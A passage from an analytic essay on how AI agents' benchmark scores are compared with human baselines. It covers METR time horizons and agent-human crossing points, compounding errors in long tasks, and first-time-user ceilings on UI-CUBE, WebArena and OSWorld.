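*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) comes close to such a test. It gives agents work that requires a series of requests to other software, first as separate segments and then as chains of up to 20 segments. GPT-5.5 completed 94.9% of the separate segments. If failures were independent, it would complete 0.949²⁰, or about 35%, of the 20-segment chains, but it completed 72.7%. Part of the difference arises because the grader omits some of the separate segments' checks when it marks a chain. The rest may be real skill, but the benchmark doesn't separate the two. The result is therefore better evidence that failures don't simply compound than that agents can recover from errors.

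Other tests find curves closer to compounding. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) measured success at increasing lengths for 36 combinations of model and task. In 28 of them, the best fit was the curve that compounding predicts, in which success falls by a constant factor with each added unit of length. In the other eight, success dropped suddenly, with strong models staying nearly perfect up to a certain length and then collapsing. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of the field, also treats independent errors as a useful starting assumption, not an established law. It cites evidence that coding agents show signs of trouble before they fail, which could not happen if each step were independent of earlier ones.

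### Failing with the plan in hand

A longer task usually requires more planning as well as more steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, removed the planning to see whether length alone would cause failures. They gave language models a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

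Almost all the models got the first step right nearly every time. But even the best model in this first experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching the 15th turn without a mistake. The models had nothing to plan, so a low score on long tasks doesn't prove that a model plans poorly.

If a model's accuracy per step were constant at *p*, it would have a 50% chance of completing ln(0.5)/ln(*p*) steps without a mistake. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. An improvement that looks tiny on a short test can therefore make much longer tasks possible, and can raise an agent's human-relative ratio sharply on a complex tier while hardly changing it on a simple one.

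However, accuracy per step fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues tested two explanations by rewriting the models' earlier answers. When all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its starting level for the smaller models, so a long record of answers causes some loss by itself. The largest models had almost no such loss. But when the researchers put mistakes into the record, accuracy at turn 100 fell further, and it kept falling as they added more, even for the largest models. They use the term self-conditioning for this tendency of a model to make more errors after seeing its own past ones.

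Self-conditioning is a real change in how a model fails during a long task, the kind Cristescu and colleagues inferred from UI-CUBE. Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering did not show this effect at turn 100, where they were equally accurate whether or not the record contained mistakes. In a separate test, Sinha and colleagues gave models many words at once and recorded the longest list they could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 reached 2,176 words and Claude 4 Sonnet 432, while large models that answered without reasoning reached no more than six.

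The task is much simpler than office work, where an agent chooses among many possible actions and can often undo a mistake. Sinha and colleagues also did not test people on the task. They say that people usually improve with practice, which would make the human-relative ratio fall even faster than compounding predicts, but the experiment doesn't measure this.

### How to detect a different kind of failure

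The clearest sign of a new weakness would be a step that an agent can do early in a task but not late, while people can do it at both points. The expenses firm could test for this by placing the same taxi receipt first, tenth and thirtieth in a batch. Under simple compounding, the agent is equally likely to enter the receipt correctly in every position, and only its chance of finishing the whole batch falls. If its accuracy on the receipt drops from 98% to 85% by the thirtieth position while the office workers' stays at 98%, something about the long task is affecting the agent but not the workers.

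The firm could then look for the cause by changing one thing at a time, as Sinha and colleagues did with the record of earlier answers. If the agent is losing track of its progress, showing a list of finished receipts on the screen should restore most of its accuracy. If it is misjudging where to click, the list should make no difference, but a larger button should help. The firm should also test people with the same changes, because if the list helped them just as much, that would suggest they share the agent's weakness.

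Sorting failures by type would also help if evaluators counted each type in each tier. For its time-horizon paper, METR sorted 63 failed runs by type and found that agents had become better at adapting after a mistake instead of repeating the same action. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) combines this sorting with controlled increases in task length, so evaluators can see whether the mix of failures changes. A stable mix would suggest that the agent makes the same kinds of errors, only more often. If lost progress caused 5% of an agent's failures on short tasks and 50% on long ones, and people showed no such shift, the agent would have a problem specific to long tasks.

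UiPath could do some of this with runs it already has. UI-CUBE's software records every action an agent takes and whether the task is complete after each one. Those records could show how many runs ended at the step limit and whether agents made more wrong clicks late in a task than at the start.

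## Comparing agents and people by task length

UI-CUBE's agents were further behind people on tasks of about 41 steps than on tasks of about 6, but two tiers are too few to show where in between the gap widened. METR, whose data Ord, Hamilton and Zhao analysed, replaces tiers with a continuous scale, the time a skilled person needs to complete a task. It summarises each agent by its time horizon, the task length at which METR predicts that the agent will succeed at a given rate, usually 50%. Time horizons are based on how long people take, but they don't compare agents' success rates with people's. A proposal on the forum LessWrong would compare them by finding the task length beyond which people do better than the agent.

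### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR first pays people to attempt its tasks, which mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these testers are professionals who average about five years of relevant experience. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. They are new to each task, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers, who would be slower than someone who already knows the project. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the results depend on a very small and biased sample of METR's peers.

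The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times people took to complete it successfully. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is √(1 × 4), or 2 hours, compared with an ordinary mean of 2.5. The geometric mean suits working times because they tend to differ by multiples, and because one very slow tester affects it less than the ordinary mean. If METR has no successful human time for a task, a researcher estimates the length.

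METR then runs each agent several times on every task, scores the runs by binary completion, and fits a curve to the results. The curve assumes that the log-odds of success fall by the same amount each time the task length *t* doubles:

log-odds of success = α − β × log₂(*t*)

With *t* in minutes, α is the agent's log-odds on a one-minute task and β is the loss with each doubling. A 50% success rate means log-odds of zero, so the 50% time horizon is the length at which log₂(*t*) = α/β. The LessWrong post, *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, lists METR's original values for GPT-5, which are α = 4.1 and β = 0.578. (The post rounds its slopes to two decimals, and the third decimal used here follows from the horizons it reports.)

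- On a 30-minute task, GPT-5's log-odds are 4.1 − 0.578 × 4.91 = 1.26, which is a success rate of 78%.
- Its 50% time horizon is 2^(4.1/0.578), or about 137 minutes.
- Its 80% time horizon, where the log-odds are ln(4) = 1.39, is about 26 minutes.

If a task takes METR's testers about 2 hours and 17 minutes, GPT-5 has a predicted 50% chance of completing it. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so GPT-5 itself usually works for less time than that. Its chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

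The calculation of GPT-5's 137-minute time horizon does not use human success rates. At that task length, GPT-5 is far behind people if they complete 95% of the tasks, but ahead of them if they complete 40%.

### Failed human attempts

METR leaves out failed human attempts when it calculates task lengths. Some testers gave up and others lacked the expertise for a particular task, so METR doesn't treat their failures as a good measure of what skilled people can do. An attempt abandoned after 40 minutes also doesn't show how long the task takes to complete.

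Leaving out failed attempts makes tasks look shorter if the people who failed would have needed more time than those who succeeded. Suppose two testers finish a task in 60 and 90 minutes and a third stops without finishing. METR's method gives a length of √(60 × 90), or about 73 minutes. If the third tester would have finished after four hours, including that time would raise the length to about 109 minutes.

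*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that taking failed attempts into account raised agents' horizons by 28 to 47%. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. This is expected, because if every task were 40% longer, every agent's horizon would also be 40% longer, and the growth rate from one model to the next would be the same.

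The estimated growth rate could still be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest testers, which ErnestScribbler could not check without more data. A task that takes an excellent programmer eight hours might take an average programmer twenty. METR's times for the hardest tasks would then be too short relative to its times for easier ones, and agents' recent progress would look slower than it was.

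Failed attempts have a much larger effect on a direct comparison between agents and people. The LessWrong post uses a curve of the same form, with α = 2.55 and β = 0.386, for METR's own testers, with failures included. Their 50% time horizon is 98 minutes, compared with 137 minutes for GPT-5. By this measure, GPT-5 was already ahead of the people whose working times define the scale.

Professional programmers can do more than an hour and a half of work, and some of the same testers completed tasks that took many hours. The 98-minute figure is low partly because it averages over everyone who attempted a task, including those who quit or were a poor match for it. The 50% threshold also lowers it, because people may well succeed less than half the time on hard tasks that take a full day. An agent that does the same isn't necessarily worse than they are.

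### Where the two curves cross

The post therefore drops the fixed threshold and looks for the length *t*\* at which the agent and the testers are equally likely to succeed. At that length their log-odds are the same:

αₐ − βₐ × log₂(*t*\*) = αₕ − βₕ × log₂(*t*\*)

Here the subscript *a* stands for the agent and *h* for the human testers. Collecting the terms gives

log₂(*t*\*) = (αₐ − αₕ) / (βₐ − βₕ)

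The curves for GPT-5 and the testers cross where the base-2 logarithm of task length in minutes is (4.1 − 2.55)/(0.578 − 0.386), or 8.07, which corresponds to about 269 minutes. GPT-5 does better than the testers on tasks shorter than about 4.5 hours and worse on longer ones. The table shows values from both curves.

| Task length | GPT-5 | METR's testers | Human-relative ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
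| 2 minutes | 97% | 90% | 1.08 |
| 30 minutes | 78% | 66% | 1.18 |
| 1 hour | 67% | 57% | 1.17 |
| 4.5 hours | 36% | 36% | 1.00 |
| 8 hours | 26% | 29% | 0.89 |
| 16 hours | 16% | 22% | 0.75 |

GPT-5 does much better than people on 30-minute tasks, but its performance falls disproportionately as tasks get longer, reaching 75% of human performance on 16-hour tasks. An evaluator who had tasks of only one of these lengths would miss this change.

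The agent and human curves cross at the same task length whether the gap between them is measured in ratios, percentage points or log-odds. The comparison of UI-CUBE's two tiers, however, depends on which scale is used.

The measure is far less stable for an agent whose curve is almost parallel to the human one. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a later OpenAI model, has a crossing point of 440 minutes. The post's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 is 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years. Opus 4.5 loses about 0.40 in log-odds with each doubling of task length, barely more than the testers do, so the denominator of the formula is close to zero. If its slope were 0.42 and its 50% horizon stayed the same, the crossing point would be about a century. If it lost slightly less per doubling than the testers, it would never fall behind them on long tasks.

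The post warns against taking 444 billion minutes literally. Its more defensible conclusion is that Opus 4.5 roughly caught up with METR's measured human curve over the range of tasks METR tested. On a 16-hour task, the fitted curves put the chance of success at about 33% for Opus 4.5 and 22% for the testers.

But that lead depends on how low the testers' success rate is. The post also includes a calculation with a stronger human curve, which has the same success rate on very short tasks but 50% instead of 22% at 16 hours. Opus 4.5's results are the same in both calculations, but with the stronger human curve its crossing point drops to 35.9 minutes, much shorter than its 50% time horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes. The ranking of the two agents also reverses, since GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's crossing point is now 39.4 minutes.

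### METR's objections and the post's replies

METR has generally given these human success rates little weight because it thinks the testers had too little incentive to finish long tasks. If so, the rates partly measure how willing people were to continue. Better-paid testers would probably outperform the original ones most on long tasks, where people have the most time to give up, and those tasks determine the slope of the human curve.

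One reply in the post is that imperfect human data is still a better standard than a threshold unrelated to human performance. On METR's human curve, people would succeed at only about 3% of tasks that take a month, so requiring an agent to reach 50% to count as human-level seems arbitrary. The 3% is an extrapolation from tasks of about a day or less. It also appears to count a month as 30 full days. For a month of ordinary working hours, the same curve gives about 7%.

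People regularly finish projects that last a month, but the post argues that such projects often consist of many fairly easy parts, whereas tasks at the long end of METR's scale may get harder as well as longer. A month-long task on the same trend might be more like proving a difficult theorem. Nobody can tell from day-long tasks whether a month-long task would resemble a series of easy parts or a difficult proof.

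The other reply is that better human data would delay agents' overtaking of people by only a few months. Crossing points had been doubling every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizons. The post fitted a curve that rises to infinity at a certain date, and used that date to predict when agents would beat people at every task length:

| Assumed human success at 16 hours | Predicted date |
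|---|---|
| 22% (METR's testers) | 2 September 2026 |
| 50% | 28 December 2026 |
| 80% | 16 April 2027 |

This reply addresses a different question from METR's objection. Even if progress is so fast that the human curve hardly affects the date, it still determines whether an agent is ahead of people today, as Opus 4.5's two crossing points show. The dates are also uncertain because, as the post acknowledges, the evidence for that type of curve depends heavily on which models the fit includes.

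METR's objection is persuasive about the exact crossing points. The post is more convincing about what to measure, since judging whether an agent is behind people requires success rates for both on the same tasks. A fixed threshold is still useful to a buyer who needs a certain reliability no matter how well people perform.

METR has since proposed its own crossing point, measured in money instead of time. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes this "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which an AI agent and a human achieve the same improvement for the same cost. The agent is the better value until spending reaches that budget, after which the human is.

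METR tried the measure on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It estimated that people need about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. Six models, given up to $10,000 per run, had expenditure horizons between zero and $3,300. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, made the training about 1% and 1.5% faster. The measure gives partial credit and needs no threshold for success, but its human baseline is also weak, because the 16-hour estimate comes from interviews with two contributors and from an AI model's guesses.

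### How easy tasks change the slope

Even with perfect human data, the crossing point would depend on the slope of the agent's curve, which is hard to estimate, partly because agents occasionally fail very easy tasks. METR's curve predicts almost certain success on those tasks, so a few failures make it flatter. A flatter curve is lower on short tasks but higher on long ones, which can lengthen a capable agent's 50% horizon.

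The effect can lower an agent's 50% horizon even when its results improve. In an analysis of its own method, METR altered the results of Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes. Although the altered results were strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

METR also found a mistake in its fitting software, which had penalised steep slopes and so made every curve slightly too flat. The correction in March 2026 cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The crossing points for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 predate this correction.

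The same analysis compared several types of curve by how well they predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. The best was a version of METR's curve in which all agents share one slope, so much of the apparent difference in slope between agents may be noise. This casts doubt on the figure of 444 billion minutes, which depends on Opus 4.5's unusually flat slope. With the slope of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 0.58, and the same 50% horizon, Opus 4.5's crossing point would be about 41 hours. That is still longer than any task in METR's suite at the time, so the finding that Opus 4.5 had caught up with METR's testers doesn't depend on its flat slope.

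### How reliable the long task lengths are

The comparison between agents and people is most interesting on long tasks, where METR has the least human data. Its Time Horizon 1.1 suite, released in January 2026, has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14 in the original. METR measured human times for only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. It measured human times for six of the 14 in the original suite, which supplied the data for the crossing points.

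Changing the tasks also changed the estimated time horizons. GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, and Opus 4.5's rose by 11%, from 289 to 320 minutes. The horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The new estimates for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 were within the old confidence intervals, which were very wide. Because estimates for older models went down and those for newer models went up, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

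Measured task lengths are imprecise too. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. A task with a true length of one hour could be recorded as 20 minutes or three hours.

On average, these errors inflate the measured lengths of the longest tasks. A task is more likely to be among the longest in the suite if its length is an overestimate, for example because the only person who finished it was unusually slow. An agent that solves it then gets credit for a longer task than it did. METR's rough correction for this reduced Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours and 38 minutes, although METR stresses that the size of the correction is very uncertain.

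The suite also had too few tasks that the best agents fail. A horizon can be estimated precisely only if an agent passes most tasks below it and fails most tasks above it, and Opus 4.6 passed some of the hardest. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that the 95% confidence interval for its horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the suite nearly saturated. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

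Another problem is that the same multiple of human time can add very different amounts of difficulty for agents. Nguyen and Fithian allowed the relation between the two to follow any smooth curve instead of assuming a straight line, and found that difficulty for agents hardly changes between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes and then rises steadily. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Difficulty tiers based on human time have the same weakness. An agent might score about the same on tiers of 3-minute and 30-minute tasks and far lower on a tier of 5-hour tasks, even if its abilities don't change abruptly at 30 minutes.

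On 20 November 2026, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some capabilities kept growing exponentially, but models were weaker on tasks that require judgement than on coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, for instance, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

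## First-time users as a ceiling

METR's testers are skilled people who are new to each task. UI-CUBE's testers were new to both the tasks and the software, and they succeeded on 61.2% of the complex tasks. Cristescu and colleagues conclude that this score "represents a realistic ceiling for current AI systems operating in enterprise environments". If they are right, a company whose agent reaches 60% should expect little further improvement. Whether they are right depends on what held the UI-CUBE testers back and whether the same things would hold an agent back.

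### What "ceiling" can mean

Suppose the expenses firm wants to know how high an agent could score on its 100 complex tasks. It could look at five figures, all invented here:

| Figure | Where it comes from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks proved solvable | Somebody has produced a result that passes the grader | 97 |
| Best possible score | All tasks that could be passed, whether or not anyone has done so | between 97 and 100 |
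| Expert's score | Accountants who use the program every day | 95 |
| Regular user's score | Office workers after a month with the program | 85 |
| First-time user's score | Office workers on their first day | 60 |

Only the best possible score is a strict ceiling. The accountants' and office workers' scores work better as minimums, because a correct pass proves that a task can be done, but people can also fail tasks that are possible.

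*WebATLAS* (2025), which introduces a web agent with memory, makes this mistake about WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on imitation websites. It states that many of the tasks "cannot be performed" because people could do only 78% of them. The figure comes from *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023), in which five computer science graduate students tried 170 of the tasks and passed 133, or 78.24%.

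WebArena deliberately includes some impossible tasks, such as finding the phone number of a shop that doesn't publish one. The right response is to report that the task can't be done. The published success rates imply that seven of the 170 tasks were of this kind and that the students got all seven right. Their 37 failures were all on tasks that the benchmark's makers consider achievable. In half of these failures, the students misunderstood the request or left something out. For example, giving the travel distance instead of the travel time doesn't show that the travel time can't be found.

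Some WebArena tasks may still be impossible to pass because of the automatic grader. *cotomi Act* (2026) found that it made mistakes on a significant share of tasks, so three people checked every result by hand. The paper's agent completed 80.4% of the tasks from the human study, and choosing among several possible actions at each step added another 3.9 points, so the students' 78% was evidently not the best possible score. The two sets of tasks may differ slightly, since *WebArena* reports 170 tasks and *cotomi Act* reports 179.

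Human scores differed even between two groups of students. Zhou and colleagues warned that other testers might do better or worse, since many of the tasks require special knowledge, such as what a merge request is in the programming tool Git. In *OSWorld*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues later had computer science students try 100 WebArena tasks, and the students passed 88%. Chance could account for much of the 10-point difference between the groups, which has a 95% interval of about 1 to 19 points. Even so, an agent at 80.4% is ahead of the first group and behind the second.

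### Would the testers' problems limit an agent?

Cristescu and colleagues attribute the human failures to typed JSON, strict checking of long sequences, complicated instructions and unfamiliar software. Some of these causes would affect an agent much more than others.

JSON formatting is the easiest cause of human failure to dismiss, because it has little to do with either agents or office work. Many of the complex tasks end with the tester typing an answer such as `{"invoice": "A-17", "total": 240}`. If a bracket or quotation mark is missing, the grader rejects the answer without checking its content. Language models write JSON all the time, but this is a serious obstacle for someone who has never programmed. Even ten years of using Salesforce wouldn't help, because using Salesforce doesn't involve typing JSON.

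JSON probably doesn't explain most of the failures, though. People averaged about 52% on the copy-paste and business-process tasks, where typed answers are common, and about 56% on the tasks in Salesforce, SAP, Workday and Concur, where the grader mostly checks the program's own data.

Under strict checking, one wrong entry fails the whole task for agents and people alike, but this doesn't fix the score at any particular level. People needed an average of 41.4 steps on the complex tasks. If every step had to be right, a success rate of 61.2% corresponds to an accuracy of about 98.8% per step. An agent with 99.9% accuracy per step would complete 96% of such tasks under the same rules. The checking is also somewhat lenient, because the graders ignore capitalization and extra spaces and allow one error in some sorting tasks.

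Complicated instructions limit an agent only if they are unclear. If an instruction has two reasonable readings and the grader accepts only one, an agent may guess wrong as often as a person does. Even when instructions are clear, people skim long ones and forget parts of them. An agent doesn't get tired of reading and can receive the full text again at every step, though it can still overlook a condition.

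*VisualWebArena* (2024) looked at similar human errors and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Seven college students attempted 230 web tasks and passed 88.7%. Several had helped write the benchmark, though nobody attempted their own tasks. Most of the mistakes were minor, like putting an item in the shopping cart instead of on the wish list. Some students gave up on a search after five to ten minutes, or picked the cheapest product without looking through all the pages. The paper points out that a strong agent should be able to avoid such failures and might therefore outperform people. That inference is more convincing than the one from UI-CUBE because it takes into account whether an agent would fail in the same ways.

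Unfamiliar software is the best candidate for a limit that people and agents share, because it also caused some of the agents' errors. But unfamiliarity is temporary, because a person can get past it by using the program for a few days, and a developer can train an agent on the program or give it the manual.

None of the four causes is a reason to expect agents to stop near 61%. An agent with all of the testers' problems and others of its own will score well below that, as the 2025 agents did, but one that reads carefully, never misplaces a bracket and knows the software could score far above it. Cristescu and colleagues limit their claim to "current" systems, which makes it safer, but the best of those scored 19.4%, so readers could learn little from the 61.2% about where they would stop.

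### How experienced users would change the result

The 61.2% that first-time users scored on UI-CUBE's complex tasks is a poor ceiling. It is also hard to use as a fair reference point, because inexperience lowers the human score much more on complex tasks than on simple ones. Pop-up calendars and dropdown lists work much the same way everywhere, so people new to UI-CUBE scored 97.9% on the simple tasks. Experience could have added at most 2.1 points to that score, compared with up to 38.8 points on the complex tasks.

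Suppose experienced users scored 100% on the simple tier and 90% on the complex one. The best agent's ratio would fall from 0.87 to 0.85 on the simple tier and from 0.32 to 0.22 on the complex tier. First-time testers therefore make the agent look better on complex work and understate its decline. Cristescu and colleagues were trying to show that the decline is large, so this error works against their argument.

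Using first-time users as the ceiling also makes agents seem to match humans too early. An agent that reached 61.2% on the complex tasks would match the first-time users but still fail 39 tasks in 100, compared with 10 for the experienced users. A firm that replaced its experienced staff because of that result would have almost four times as many failures to fix.

On the log-odds scale, whether the best agent falls further behind people on the complex tier can depend on the human score used. The gap on the simple tier is 2.12. The table shows the gap on the complex tier for different human scores, with the agent's score held at 19.4%.

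| Human score, complex tier | Agent's ratio to people | Log-odds gap | Change from simple tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61.2% (first-time users) | 0.32 | 1.88 | narrows |
| 67% | 0.29 | 2.13 | about the same |
| 75% | 0.26 | 2.52 | widens |
| 90% | 0.22 | 3.62 | widens |
| 95% | 0.20 | 4.37 | widens |

By this measure, the agent appears to catch up slightly with first-time users on complex tasks. That conclusion would reverse if the users' score were above about 67%, which is close enough to their actual 61.2% for chance to matter. Cristescu and colleagues don't report how many people they tested or how many attempts those people made. The agents' scores suggest there were 67 complex tasks, and 41 successes in 67 attempts would give 61.2%. If those attempts were independent, the 95% interval would run from 49% to 72%, and four more successes would have reversed the conclusion. The testers' average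 working time suggests 80 attempts instead, which would give an interval of 50% to 71% that still includes the reversal point.

The table keeps the human score on the simple tier at 97.9%, which slightly exaggerates the effect of experience. If experienced users failed only one of the 136 simple tasks, the gap on that tier would be 3.19, and it would widen on the complex tier only if they scored above about 85% there. The gap would therefore still widen at 90% and narrow at 75%.

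Nobody has published the scores of experienced users on UI-CUBE, so the 90% is a guess. The closest evidence comes from WorkArena++, where people scored 93.9% on office workflows after what Cristescu and colleagues describe as minimal training. The tasks and the checking were different from UI-CUBE's, but the result suggests that people can score well above 61% on office workflows after a little instruction.

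### Contractors and maintainers

METR has measured how much familiarity matters in programming. It took real issues from its own code and compared the maintainers, who look after that code, with contractors who were competent programmers but had never seen it. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the contractors took roughly 5 to 18 times as long:

| Contractor's time | Contractor's score (maximum 1) | Multiple of maintainer's time |
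|---|---|---|
| 113 minutes | 0.25 | about 5.5 |
| 69 minutes | 1 | 14 |
| 93 minutes | 0.75 | 18.6 |

Two of the three contractors also failed to get full marks, so the times understate how far behind they were. The 69-minute result comes from a slightly different version of the issue, and three cases are too few for a reliable average. But an effect this large is unlikely to come only from differences in talent, and METR describes an obvious cause, which is that the contractors often didn't know the tools used in the code. For example, they had to find out what DVC was (a program that tracks versions of data files).

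These multiples would have a large effect on time horizons. Under METR's usual method, an agent that can do the 69-minute issue gets credit for a task of over an hour, although a maintainer finishes it in five minutes. METR estimated in January 2026 that horizons double every 131 days. At that rate, a factor of 5.5 to 18.6 equals about 11 to 18 months of progress. The effect on METR's published horizons should be smaller, because METR designed most of its benchmark tasks to need little background knowledge. METR also notes that its testers are probably more skilled than the average software engineer, which has the opposite effect of making tasks look shorter.

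The contractors' times predicted the agents' results better than the maintainers' times did. The issue that took a contractor 93 minutes required simple comments in ten files and was the easiest one for the maintainers, at five minutes. The models, from 2025 or earlier, failed it in all 30 runs. Someone who relied on the maintainers' time would have expected them to succeed.

So the contractors were the better guide to how hard an issue would be for an agent, probably because neither knew the code's history. They would still be the wrong standard for deciding whether an agent could replace a maintainer. An agent that only matched the contractors would produce patches that often need correcting, for issues that the current maintainers fix in minutes.

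Being new to a project also hindered the contractors and the models in different ways. The models usually knew the tools that puzzled the contractors, but struggled to keep track of a large body of code.

### OSWorld's 72.36%

OSWorld's human score also comes from first-time users, and agents have since passed it. Xie and colleagues had computer science students attempt all 369 tasks. They describe the students as having basic software skills but no earlier contact with the tasks or the software. The score of 72.36% equals 267 successes in 369, so each task apparently had one attempt.

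The students did about equally well on every kind of task:

| Category | Human success rate |
|---|---|
| Operating system | 75.0% |
| Office programs | 71.8% |
| Everyday programs (browser, email, video player) | 70.5% |
| Professional programs (code editor, image editor) | 73.5% |
| Workflows across several programs | 73.3% |

The students' failures were spread evenly across programs, which suggests causes that can arise in any of them, such as unclear instructions, faulty tasks and carelessness. If unfamiliar software had caused most of the failures, the students should have done better with a web browser than with an image editor. Epoch AI, in its review of OSWorld, assumes a similar mix of causes and notes that the original paper contains no analysis of the errors. Unfamiliarity may have slowed the students more than it made them fail. The median task took under two minutes, but a significant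 number took 15 minutes or longer, and Epoch AI suspects that the students spent much of that time learning programs such as the image editor GIMP.

In 2024 the best agent scored 12.2%. On Steel.dev's leaderboard, the first agent to pass the students was TheAGI Company's OSAgent, with 76.3% in October 2025. A month later, Cristescu and colleagues called another first-time users' score a realistic ceiling. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 72.7% in February 2026, and GPT-5.4 reached 75.0% in March. *OSWORLD 2.0* reports a score of 83.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, which completed only 20.6% of the much longer workflows in OSWORLD 2.0 itself. By August, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max had reached 86.1%.

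These scores are all from OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the benchmark, while the students took the original. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes how a team of about ten people worked through some 300 reported problems. They repaired tasks that had broken when websites changed, made vague instructions more precise, and changed graders to accept correct solutions they had rejected. For example, a correct solution to a task to double the line spacing of two paragraphs could be marked wrong depending on what happened to the empty line between them.

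Many of these faults would have lowered people's scores too, so students would probably score above 72.36% on the revised tasks. This isn't certain, because some new instructions add restrictions, such as using only GIMP's built-in features, and Xie and colleagues had already fixed some faults found during the human tests.

XLANG Lab reported no new human test. It used the original study's estimate that people score about 72%, and calculated that the best agent of July 2025, at 60.76%, had reached 84.4% of human capability. This ratio divides the agent's score on the revised tasks by a human score on the original ones. If people would score 80% on the revised tasks, the agent's ratio would be 76%.

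Opus 4.8 has a larger lead. To match its 83.5%, the students would have had to pass 41 more of the 369 tasks, or 40% of the ones they failed. The revision alone could have made that much difference, but this seems unlikely, so Opus 4.8 is probably ahead of first-time users on the revised tasks. Nobody has tested people who use these programs every day, so how Opus 4.8 compares with them is unknown.

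The best possible score is uncertain as well. Epoch AI judged that about 10% of the tasks still had serious errors. If all of these errors made tasks impossible to pass, the highest possible score would be about 90%, close to what the latest agents achieve. But some of the errors make tasks too easy to pass. In one task, the user can't select the right cell because the spreadsheet is zoomed in too far, and the grader accepts any lower zoom level, even an unreadable 10%.

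*OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark covering five operating systems, still uses the 2024 human results as its reference and reports that its own tasks take people 1.80 times as long. That ratio compares its average of 201 seconds with OSWorld's median of 112 seconds. OSWorld's average must be higher than its median because some of its tasks are very slow, so the real difference is probably smaller.

### When first-time users are the right comparison

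Testing first-time users makes sense when the question is how quickly someone can learn something new, which is why ARC-AGI-3 uses first-time players. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9% on the benchmark. It quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, who said the model had beaten the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of levels and called this a step change in how efficiently models learn to handle new environments. People who had practised the games for a week would be the wrong baseline for that claim, because they would already have learned them.

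Companies sometimes face the same question, for example when they have just bought new software and have no experienced users yet.

But UI-CUBE is not a good test of learning, because such a test needs software that is about equally new to people and agents. UI-CUBE's programs imitate Salesforce, SAP and other well-known products. The language models behind the agents were probably trained on manuals and forum posts about the originals, while the testers had never used the programs. The models hadn't been trained on these particular imitations, though, so it is hard to judge who had the advantage.

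A single success rate also combines the effects of learning, typing, reading and patience. To measure learning, an evaluator could give each participant a series of tasks in the same program and record how quickly their scores rise. UI-CUBE has eight tasks for each office program, so testers who did several of them may have been fairly familiar with the program by the last one. Cristescu and colleagues don't report how they divided the tasks among the testers.

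Agents would also need a way to learn during such a test. The people tested by Yin and colleagues did better and took about half as long when they immediately repeated a task, but the agents kept no memory between runs, so they could not improve in the same way.

This difference matters more the longer the work goes on. Suppose a new employee's success rate on expense claims rises steadily from 60% to 90% over the first 100 claims and then stays there, while an agent without memory scores 65% on every claim. The agent is ahead on the first day, but over the first 1,000 claims the employee averages 88.5%, more than 23 points above the agent.

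## Which people are tested and which of their scores is used

After deciding whether to test beginners or experienced users, evaluators still have to turn many people's results into one number. Depending on how they do it, the same results can put an agent slightly behind people or far ahead of them.

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learn2Play Bench*, gave college students and agents 20 text games with hidden rules. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted, but hard work doesn't. Between 21 and 30 students tried each game over five or ten rounds, and each player's result was their best round. The strongest agent, Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Opus 5, scored 81.8. The students' score depends on how many of them count:

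| Students counted in each game | Students' score | Agent's ratio to students |
|---|---|---|
| Best student | 84.3 | 0.97 |
| Best three | 79.1 | 1.03 |
| Best five | 75.1 | 1.09 |
| All students | 43.6 | 1.88 |

Li and colleagues conclude that top-performing people outscore the best agent, but this is true only in the first row. The 84.3 in that row isn't any one person's score, because the best student can be different in each game.

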